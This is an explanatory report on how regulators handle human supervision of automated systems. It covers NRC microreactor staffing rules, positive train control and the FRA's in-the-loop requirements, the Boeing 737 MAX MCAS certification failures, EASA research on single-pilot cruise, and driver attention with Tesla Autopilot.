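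The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on May 1, proposes a new Part 57 for licensing small reactors quickly and in large numbers. The agency expects some of these reactors to arrive in a few transportable containers, for use in remote communities, at military bases or in disaster relief. Such places are unlikely to have a pool of licensed operators nearby. The proposal has a separate subpart for operator licensing and human factors, so these reactors would not follow Part 55 or the existing Part 53.

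President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. The order set a deadline of November 23, 2026 for the final microreactor rule, which was still pending in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a different measure, on the use of test data from government reactor programmes, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.

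The NRC has also published its proposed revision of Part 55, as part of a large package whose title begins *Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing*. The NRC's slides for a February panel, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), identify that package as the one that revises operators' licences, and the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists Part 55 among the parts it amends. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the changes in what is evidently the same package would apply to existing plants as well as new ones and include more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The public had until November 9, 2026 to comment, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*.

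### Should the law fix the number of operators?

The case against the specific numbers in fixed staffing rules is strong. They describe one kind of plant, and no experiment shows that two senior operators and two operators are the right crew for it, let alone for a reactor that cools itself. Adding people also does not reliably improve vigilance. An operator with nothing to do at the controls of a passive reactor is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, and having a second operator there may not help. A staffing plan based on function allocation and task analysis at least specifies what each person is there to do.

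Cost is also part of the argument. In Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, describes the change as removing friction from frameworks written when engineers knew much less about the technology. An agency official also quoted there expects approvals within 18 months and applications that cost half as much or less. Staffing accounts for only some of the expected savings, which come from Part 53 as a whole.

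However, a staffing plan depends on the applicant's own analysis being right, while a fixed number of operators does not. One commenter noted that risk assessment has limited capabilities and that its scenarios are incomplete. The NRC answered that it would judge defence in depth application by application, but reviewing the analysis this way does not make the scenarios more complete. Another commenter feared that plant-specific staffing plans would leave states and the public less able to understand or challenge what a plant is required to do. The NRC replied that each plan would be public and similarly organised. That helps with access, but outsiders will still find it harder to judge a plan than to count operators against a table.

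The Three Mile Island accident supports arguments both for limiting operators' control and for keeping people involved. The plant would probably have come through with little damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, which argues for designs that people cannot override. But the automation did not close the stuck valve, and the accident got worse until a person worked out that it was open. A designer who had foreseen that fault would have given the plant a way to deal with it. Even a good analysis leaves some faults unforeseen, and the NRC still wants an engineer available for those.

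The risk is greatest at self-reliant plants, which are designed on the assumption that operators will not need to step in. If the safety analysis is wrong, the operators who have to do so will be those with the lightest licensing requirements under Part 53, even though, by Bainbridge's argument, they may need the most training.

For ordinary plants, replacing the table with a tested staffing plan looks like an improvement, provided the test is demanding and guidance continues to call for it. For self-reliant plants, much more depends on the design staying as the NRC approved it. Section 53.805 requires the operating company to ensure that the plant still meets the five criteria after any later changes. Industry commenters wanted this duty deleted because they said it duplicated the ordinary rules on plant modifications, but the NRC kept it.

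## Train control systems in the United States

Engineers, as American railroads call train drivers, supervise automatic systems as reactor operators do, but on main lines an automatic system also monitors them. Positive train control (PTC) stops the train when the engineer should have done so and has not. The engineer still has to notice when PTC goes wrong, and on many freight trains also supervises software that works the throttle and brakes.

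### The Chatsworth collision

On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages and had missed the signal. The conductor was in the passenger cars, so nobody else was in the cab to see it. The signal was working, but no system linked it to the train's brakes.

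Less than five weeks later, the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law. It required PTC on main lines that carry passengers and on the largest railroads' main lines that carry chemicals toxic to inhale. PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch set the wrong way. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the track and receives signal indications and temporary speed limits by radio. It uses the train's position, speed and weight to calculate where braking must begin. It warns the engineer first and applies the brakes if the engineer does not respond.

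The idea was old by then. In 2001 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, noted that accident investigators had studied 50 major collisions that such a system could have prevented. But the agency had told Congress three times that the safety benefits were too small to justify the cost. The preamble to *Standards for Development and Use of Processor-Based Signal and Train Control Systems* (2005), a rule on computerised signalling, repeated an advisory committee's estimates. The committee had estimated that a basic system on the largest railroads would cost about $1.2 billion over 20 years and avoid accidents worth about $500 million, while a more capable system would cost $7.8 billion and avoid accidents worth about $850 million. One more collision could hardly make the benefits exceed the costs, but after Chatsworth Congress no longer treated that comparison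 as decisive.

Railroads finished installing positive train control (PTC) on every line required to have it in December 2020, and it now operates on nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). It protects well against a lapse like the one at Chatsworth. But if PTC fails, safety depends on an engineer who may have come to rely on it.

### What Appendix E asks of designers

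*Appendix E to Part 236* of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations addresses that problem in its rules on the design of displays and controls for PTC and other computerised signalling. The first hazard it lists is "reduced situational awareness and over-reliance", two findings of human factors research that few laws name so directly. The Federal Railroad Administration explained in 2005 that both can follow when a person goes from controlling a system to passively monitoring it.

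Under the appendix, a design must give the operator active functions to perform, feedback on the results, and information about what the automation is doing and how well. "The operator must be 'in-the-loop.'" Five methods follow:

- The system must require the operator to initiate action to operate the train and to remain in the loop for at least 30 minutes at a time.
- It must give timely feedback on its automated actions, the reasons for them, and the effects of the operator's own actions.
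- It must warn the operator in advance when it needs the operator to act.
- The design must equalise the operator's workload.
- The design must not distract from safety duties.

The feedback rule requires more than most displays provide. A message that the brakes have come on would not be enough, because the engineer also needs to know why, for example that a speed limit begins in half a mile. Advance warning gives a person who has stopped following the situation closely some time to work out what is happening. The FRA's own reason was that people overreact when they learn of a problem only once it is an emergency.

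The agency used "equal workload" to mean more help for the engineer when the job is busy and less when it is quiet. This fits the research on workload, but it has a drawback that the agency did not discuss. If the automation takes over more of the work whenever traffic gets complicated, the engineer gets the least practice at the hardest part of the job.

Other rules aim to reduce demands on memory and attention. Designers must combine related data so that an operator never has to remember more than three items at once, and must test decision aids to confirm that they save time or improve decisions. Safety-critical controls should require more than one deliberate movement, and warnings must match the level of danger. Some of the display rules are very detailed, allowing no more than seven colours across a group of screens and no full QWERTY keyboards.

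Some of these detailed rules are confusing or out of date. Under one item, designers are to put critical information in the centre of the operator's field of view by placing urgent items in the upper left-hand corner. Another requires displays to comply with a 1988 standard. The FRA's later recommendations for locomotive electronics cite the standard's 2007 edition "or more recent", but the binding appendix still cites the 1988 edition. Industry commenters on the new reactor rules feared that those rules would become outdated in the same way.

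The FRA revised *Appendix E to Part 236* in 2010, after the Chatsworth collision, and added the rule against distracting the operator. It also removed the 2005 text's explanation of what situation awareness meant in a cab, including where the train was in relation to other relevant things, how the situation was developing, and what others were expected to do. That list was useful because a reviewer could have checked a display against each item. The current text requires only that the design "enhance an operator's situation awareness".

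### Where the 30 minutes came from

The rulemaking record explains the 30-minute rule but gives no source for the number. The appendix began as the work of a human factors team within the Federal Railroad Administration's advisory committee, whose members included railroads, unions and suppliers. The agency's 2001 proposal said that sustaining the operator's action for at least 30 minutes keeps the operator involved and resistant to distraction, and gave "management by consent rather than management by exception" as an example. Under management by consent, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the automation acts only if a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person objects.

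The 2005 final rule repeated this explanation almost word for word. Neither document cites a study for the figure, but both mention a research document in the rulemaking file with many references to the literature, so the figure may come from there. The team did have expert advice on the general problem. In March 1999 the FRA asked the team for the paper that became *Reliance and Distraction Effects in PTC Automation*, by Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey. Sheridan also co-wrote the ten-level scale.

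The team may have had in mind Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring. That limit would support a maximum time out of the loop, but the appendix sets a minimum time in the loop and does not specify how often these periods must occur. Taken alone, the clause would allow software to drive for four hours, hand over to the engineer for 30 minutes, and then resume control.

### How binding the appendix is

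The five methods follow the words "Designers must consider at a minimum the following methods", yet each method also contains its own "must". A designer could argue that the only duty is to consider the methods, and that a written reason for rejecting the 30-minute rule would satisfy that duty. A regulator could answer that "the system must" is the wording of a requirement, not a suggestion.

The wording favours the designer, at least for the methods, because it only requires designers to "consider" them. The preceding sentences, which require active functions, feedback and information, don't use that word and are more clearly binding. A 2026 study for the FRA likewise lists the hazards that designers must consider when it summarises the appendix, but leaves out the 30 minutes.

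The Federal Railroad Administration's explanations favour the stricter reading. In 2005 it said that the requirement "provides" the 30 minutes, and it called compliance with the principles in Appendix E "essential" to its human factors concerns. When commenters asked it to make clear that a neighbouring appendix on safety analysis was informative only, it changed "requirements" there to "objectives", but it reported no such change to Appendix E.

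However, the same rule provides for "full automatic operation", in which the engineer may be a passive monitor. The FRA acknowledged that it had not addressed every safety issue this raises and said it did not want to discourage such systems. A railroad that uses one must identify in its safety plan every hazard the engineer is expected to deal with, and set the intervals for training that maintains the engineer's skills. The training requirement is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's point about skill, but allowing the engineer to monitor passively is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule that the operator must always be in the loop.

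The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) must approve each railroad's PTC safety plan, so much depends in practice on what it asks for during its review. In a technical bulletin, the agency conceded that the extent of compliance with performance-based rules "often can be highly subjective" (FRA, 2020). It issued guidance on safety plans to reduce the problem. Appendix E is legally binding but contains no test of whether engineers can supervise the finished system. The nuclear regulator's NUREG-0711 includes a comparable validation test with operators, although it is only guidance.

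### Recording what people are expected to do

Any safety case for a supervised system contains assumptions about the supervisor. A railroad might assume that engineers respond to 99 of every 100 warnings, or that they will notice when PTC has the wrong speed limit. The railroad can later find out that an assumption was wrong only if someone wrote it down.

*Appendix F to Part 229* of the same code addresses this for electronic locomotive controls. The safety analysis "should also document any assumptions regarding human performance", in a form that makes it easier to compare them later with experience in service. The whole appendix consists of recommended practices, so it repeats the 30-minute rule only as a recommendation.

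For signalling and train control, *Appendix B to Part 236* requires the railroad to document its assumptions about human performance in a form that allows later comparison. A railroad may use other criteria for its risk assessment if it shows the Federal Railroad Administration that they are equally suitable.

In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration also advised that assumptions should cover every category of unsafe act, including slips and lapses, which some methods of estimating human reliability assume never happen. The agency did not ask for a separate database on human performance, but it expected railroads to keep what relevant data they could. It knew such data were scarce. Researchers at the University of Virginia were building a risk model for the new systems, and by 2003 human factors was the part that still seemed likely to need rethinking, because useful data were hard to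 get.

This is one of the better ideas in oversight law because it makes the supervisor's reliability a claim that can be checked against experience. The benefits office described earlier could do the same by recording what share of wrong refusals it expects its officers to catch. The weakness is that both appendices call for records that could be compared, but neither requires anyone to compare them.

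The limited evidence from PTC in service suggests that a comparison would be worthwhile. A 2021 analysis of confidential close-call reports involving PTC found that 68% of respondents thought the system had not worked as advertised, and some described it failing to enforce a stop signal. People who report close calls are not a random sample of engineers, so the figure doesn't measure how often PTC fails, but the reports do show that engineers sometimes have to catch its failures.

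### The two-person crew rule

In April 2024 the FRA issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Some existing one-person operations could continue, and a railroad could apply to start a new one by submitting a risk assessment.

The FRA relied heavily on studies of what conductors do. Freight conductors remind the engineer of approaching speed limits and work zones, talk to dispatchers, and leave the cab to deal with broken-down equipment. PTC replaces only part of this work. Supporters of the rule also pointed to Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train left unattended by its one-person crew ran away in 2013 and killed 47 people. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

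Railroads replied that no accident data showed two-person crews to be safer. They cited one-person freight crews in Europe and on some short American lines, and argued that PTC now catches the errors a second person used to catch. The FRA had conceded in 2016 that it had no reliable statistics either way. It withdrew an earlier crew-size proposal in 2019, and a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021.

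Neither side's evidence settles whether trains need a second crew member. Studies of conductors' tasks show that the second person is useful, but they cannot predict how many accidents removing that person would cause. European freight trains are a weak comparison because they are usually much shorter than American ones. Research gives little support for keeping the conductor as a second monitor of the automation, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that working in a team did not prevent automation bias. The case is stronger for physical work that PTC cannot do, such as walking back along a two-mile train to find a broken coupling.

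Inspectors can check crew size more easily than they can check compliance with the duty to keep an operator in the loop, but a full crew does not ensure that anyone is paying attention. For example, the commuter train that crashed at Chatsworth had both an engineer and a conductor.

The rule took effect on June 10, 2024, and railroads asked the federal courts of appeals to set it aside.

### An assistant for supervising the automation

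The FRA has also paid for research on the cab itself. *User-Centered Design for Railroad Automation* (Cowen, Haaren and colleagues, 2026), the study that left the 30 minutes out of its summary of Appendix E, reports work done in 2022 and 2023. It starts from the observation that suppliers add each new system to the cab with its own display. One example is Trip Optimizer, which controls the throttle and brakes to save fuel. There is no standard way to integrate such products with the control stand that the industry requires, so displays can disagree and engineers can lose track of what each system is doing.

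Cowen and colleagues broke the engineer's job into critical tasks, traced the workflow from leaving one yard to arriving at another, and looked for surges in workload. They concluded that engineers need help to detect, classify and handle abnormalities while automation is driving the train, especially when they are busy.

They propose an "Automation Awareness Assistant", or A3, which would maintain a model of the trip, including the train's location and length, its schedule and the surrounding traffic, and compare it with the train's actual performance. When something looked wrong, A3 would alert the engineer and suggest what to do. This would provide some of the feedback that Appendix E requires, and it would organize information around the engineer's tasks instead of scattering it across several screens.

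The study's argument for keeping the engineer in charge is less convincing. Cowen and colleagues argue that a person must make the final choice because working out what caused a set of sensor readings is a problem of induction, which no computation can solve with certainty. But people cannot solve such problems with certainty either. Who should decide depends on whether the person or the computer makes fewer serious errors, and on whether the person can catch the computer's errors.

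The first phase of work on A3 produced no prototype and tested nothing with engineers, so the claim that A3 will improve situation awareness is still a prediction. The second phase is meant to build a prototype, test its usability, and determine how much alerting engineers need and where alerts should appear. A3 would also be another automated system for engineers to supervise, and they could come to depend on it as Skitka's students depended on their aid. The most informative trial would therefore include both faults that A3 misses and wrong suggestions.

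## Airliner flight decks and the Boeing 737 MAX

The main human factors rule for airliners sets requirements for the equipment, whereas the American rules for train cabs try to keep the operator active. A trained crew must be able to do its job with the equipment and recover from the mistakes that people make when using it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, adopted this rule in 2013 as section 25.1302 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. By March 2019, two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

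### What section 25.1302 requires

The rule came from a working group on human factors, which told the FAA in June 2004 that flight deck design contributes to pilots' errors and that the existing rules needed to deal with this more explicitly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the group's proposals in 2006. The FAA followed seven years later with *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The rule covers equipment that pilots use from their seats, and it has four main requirements:

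- Pilots must have the controls and information they need for every task the equipment involves.
- Controls and information must be clear, and pilots must be able to reach and use them as quickly and as often as the task demands. Where safety depends on it, pilots must be able to see the effects of their own actions.
- The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and pilots must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
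- As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service.

Under the third requirement, if an autopilot switches from climbing at a set rate to holding a set speed, pilots should be able to predict the change, tell which mode the autopilot is in, and take over if it is the wrong one. The fourth requirement covers some deliberate errors. The FAA gives the example of a crew that ignores a genuine alert because it looks like another false alarm. The fourth requirement does not cover malicious or reckless acts, acts under duress, or errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand.

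An applicant usually shows compliance by following an advisory circular, which is not binding. The methods range from comparison with a proven design to analysis, simulator trials and flight tests. Equipment that is more novel, complex or integrated needs more evidence. Under the circular, the applicant should also describe what the crew is meant to conclude and do when two displays conflict. Cessna complained that the criteria were highly subjective and that regulators had little experience applying them. The FAA replied that having no criteria caused more disagreement.

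The main American pilots' union wanted the rule to favour designs that keep the crew actively involved, much as Appendix E does for trains. The FAA refused to require this for every system because it could add a lot of work. It agreed only that the design should let the crew understand the situation, detect failures and see in time when to step in. This is reasonable, since forcing people to take part in everything can overload them, but it makes safety depend on whether the crew can detect the failure.

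*Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (2019), a NASA report by Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, lists 40 ways in which a flight deck should support its crew. The researchers looked for an FAA rule behind each and found none for some. They considered the certification rules too narrow overall, but thought section 25.1302 was a step in the right direction.

### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

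The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high.

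The aircraft had two angle of attack sensors, and MCAS used one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore set it off.

Boeing accepted this design because its safety assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. The more serious classes were "hazardous" and "catastrophic". FAA guidance does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a higher rating would have made relying on one sensor hard to justify.

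The "major" rating depended in turn on assumptions about what pilots would do. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed they would immediately retrim the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column and carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure from memory, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. A 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put the expected response time at four seconds, but found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

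Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but left out most of what a real crew would face. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. It did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement, or the other warnings that the fault would produce. Boeing told the NTSB that it was assessing the response to the movement, whatever the cause. When it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

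### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, went off as the aircraft left the ground. Airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and the first officer asked air traffic control for both. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. All 189 people on board died.

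On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same fault and landed safely. After several rounds of trimming against MCAS, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists. Their flight shows that pilots could recover from the fault, but it does little to support the assumption that they would recognise it at once.

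After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle of attack reading and told pilots to switch off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. Four months later, on March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right one just after take-off. The crew faced the same stick shaker and conflicting readings, as well as a general caution light. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS input. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to the preliminary accident report, the first officer said that trimming by hand was not working. Flight recorder data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS made another input,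 and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. On these flights the movement came in bursts of about ten seconds and stopped when the pilots trimmed against it. The stick shaker and false airspeeds also suggested other problems that had different checklists, and the Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights each responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. It compared the two accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked the airspeed probes.

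The pilots' share of the blame is still disputed. When Ethiopian investigators published their final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered, and that the investigators had written too little about how the pilots handled trim and thrust. Certification depends more on whether ordinary crews would recover reliably enough to justify the "major" rating than on whether an able crew could have saved the aircraft. Crews recovered on only one of three flights, which is strong evidence against Boeing's rating despite the small sample.

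### Why the human factors rule did not prevent the accidents

Section 25.1302 almost certainly did not apply to the new parts of the 737 MAX. An applicant who changes an existing design normally must meet the rules in force on the date of application, and Boeing applied in 2012, before the rule took effect on July 2, 2013. Even if Boeing had applied later, the rule might not have applied, because section 21.101 lets a changed design avoid newer rules if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the part in question, or if compliance would add little safety or be impractical.

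Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, had pointed to this weakness during the rulemaking. It said that most certification projects were changes to aircraft that already had certificates, and that these often did not have to meet the latest rules. It also said that very few applicants had truly complied with the European version. The FAA replied that it had already accounted for the cost of updating changed designs. It predicted that its own rule would add no safety benefit because manufacturers met the European standard or intended to. The 737 MAX was the kind of project Garmin had described. The FAA also excused it from parts of a newer rule on crew alerts because it accepted that full compliance would be impractical.

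It is unclear whether the rule would have made a difference if it had applied. Software that pilots don't know about and that repeatedly moves the stabiliser because of a false reading is hard to describe as predictable and unambiguous. The advisory circular's question about conflicting displays would also have led Boeing directly to the warnings it left out of its simulator test. But an applicant could have answered with another assumption about well-trained pilots. An older rule, section 25.1309, already required designs that minimise crew errors, and guidance under that rule let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately.

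In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by then but that certification did not require them. It made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop validated tools for checking assumptions about pilots and then write them into its rules. It also called for displays that help crews find the most urgent action when several alerts go off together.

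### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* traces the reforms to inquiries that questioned how the FAA reviewed changes to existing designs, how much it delegated to manufacturers, and what the FAA and manufacturers assumed about how pilots would react.

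Under section 44743 of title 49, *Pilot training requirements*, the FAA may not certify a new or changed airliner unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. The assumptions must rest on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must take account of what human factors experts generally agree on. This provision of the Act would have ruled out assuming, without support, that pilots act immediately. However, the ban starts only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another section of the Act, and Congress set no fallback date, so a delay in those regulations delays the whole requirement.

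Other parts of the Act do not depend on that step. Section 44704(e) requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function or changes the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose handling problems that would break the rules if software did not correct them, which closely matches what MCAS was for. Flight manuals must explain these systems and what to do when they fail. A company that knowingly violates these requirements faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

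Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. Congress also barred manufacturers from offering such incentives before the FAA has set the training requirements, and it required the agency to review their training proposals independently. Company test pilots are a poor guide to how an average crew will react. When the FAA evaluates training for a new airliner, it must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from both American and foreign carriers, as FLYING Magazine's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* describes.

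Since December 27, 2022, new airliners have also needed an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs whose makers applied for certification before the Act are exempt. For the 737 MAX, Congress instead required safety enhancements. New MAX aircraft must have them starting one year after the largest version, the 737-10, is certified, and all MAX aircraft in service must have them starting three years after that certification.

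The FAA made its largest change to the certification rules in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on September 26 of that year. The rule standardises how manufacturers assess failures across an aircraft's systems, including flight controls. Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) reports that the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations. The FAA's summary presents the rule as a response to past accidents and new flight-control technology, and does not mention pilots' response times.

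Industry has worked on that problem through guidance. In GAMA (2023), the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes and added 15 of its own, on subjects including crew assumptions, response times and the rules for changed products. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists two later guides, one from December 2024 on predicting crew errors and one from December 2025 on choosing representative test pilots. Both address weaknesses in how Boeing tested MCAS, but manufacturers don't have to follow them.

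### Do pilots lose their skills?

Assumptions about how pilots will respond also depend on whether they keep the skills they need when automation fails. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about. Their instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse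 at these tasks.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about manual control than Casner's study. When 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, those with less recent practice flew less precisely. The study was much larger than Casner's and measured fine control, where a modest loss is easier to detect. Together, the two studies suggest that handling becomes less precise without practice, but that diagnosis may be the more dangerous weakness. The 737 MAX crews had to recognise a false reading amid several warnings, which is closer to the tasks that Casner's pilots found hard.

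Training rules now put more weight on handling the aircraft. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires airlines to train pilots in manual flying, monitoring, and recovery from stalls and upsets (unintended extreme attitudes), and to give extra help to pilots who perform poorly. In the same year the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow. This costs little and gives pilots the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended, but hand flying with a working map display does not exercise the skills that had faded most in Casner's study. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate way to check whether pilots were maintaining their manual flying and monitoring skills.

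Section 25.1302 leaves manual skill to these training rules. An advisory committee later asked the FAA to consider including skill-related errors in its assessments of human performance, and to require systematic human factors analysis of safety-critical functions in changed designs. The FAA replied that it would evaluate existing rules, policies and industry standards on how people and machines interact (FAA, 2022).

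### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relying even more on automation. Large airliners in Europe must have two pilots on duty, with narrow exceptions such as a short rest. Under the manufacturers' proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other slept. The autopilot would stay on throughout, and the pilot flying would wake the other if something failed or the work became too much. The manufacturers argue that flight decks are already highly automated, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the missing pilot.

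EASA commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot on duty would be as safe as flying with two. For the *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey, published research and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

One reason is that pilots check each other. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the pilots found the mistake only when the second returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software could check some, but not all, predictable tasks in this way.

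Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The experimental procedure kept the newly woken pilot out of all decisions for 15 minutes, which most participants found hard to follow. Some called it unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one waking up. Crews also had trouble working as a team again after an interrupted rest, partly because the resting pilot had gone so long without following the flight. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the simulated solo periods lasted up to 150 minutes.

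The pilot flying might also fall ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors cannot yet detect illness as well as a person sitting alongside, particularly when the illness is partial or subtle. Software that looks for illogical control inputs is little use in a long cruise that needs no inputs. Healthy pilots also go only a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks, and a pilot flying alone cannot leave the seat.

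Some results were more favourable to the manufacturers. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not it followed an interrupted rest period, and pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable, though they were bored. But few pilots took part, and the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Rutten and colleagues also could not judge several of the proposed systems because manufacturers had not supplied the details. Their conclusion is therefore only that the arrangement has not been shown to be safe, and a future flight deck might still make it safe. Even so, requiring the manufacturer to produce evidence before anyone relies on an assumption about pilots is better than the approach taken in certifying MCAS.

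EASA accepted the result but noted that it applies to current cockpit designs. It has redirected its rulemaking towards advanced technology for two-pilot flight decks. In the longer term it envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness, but it wants experience from two-pilot flights before it considers a smaller crew. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) noted that the agency had signalled this outcome in its safety plan that January.

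IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, told the International Civil Aviation Organization that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. That position is firmer than the conclusion of the European research, which left the question open for future technology.

Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in areas such as the cockpit. In the same month the FAA withdrew its permission for pilots to fly some Cessna Citation business jets alone, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). These jets are much smaller than airliners, but the decision suggests that operators may not keep to the conditions on which a regulator allowed one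 pilot to do the work of two, a risk that simulator trials are unlikely to reveal.

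## Cars whose driver must keep watching the road

Millions of drivers now supervise cars that steer and brake for themselves, with no training for the job and no employer checking on them. A car owner can start on the drive home from the dealer, whereas airline pilots train for years before they supervise an autopilot with passengers on board.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises at all times. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 car does not need anyone to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere. The levels describe who is responsible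 for watching the road, not how capable the car is, so the person in the driving seat of a Level 2 car is still the driver even if the car crosses a city without help.

### Where drivers look

In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (2021), Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT studied Tesla owners using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, on ordinary highway trips. They coded where drivers looked before and after 290 moments when the driver switched Autopilot off for routine reasons. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer. They also made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, such as mirror checks. They made more glances down or at the centre screen, and 22% of those lasted over two seconds.

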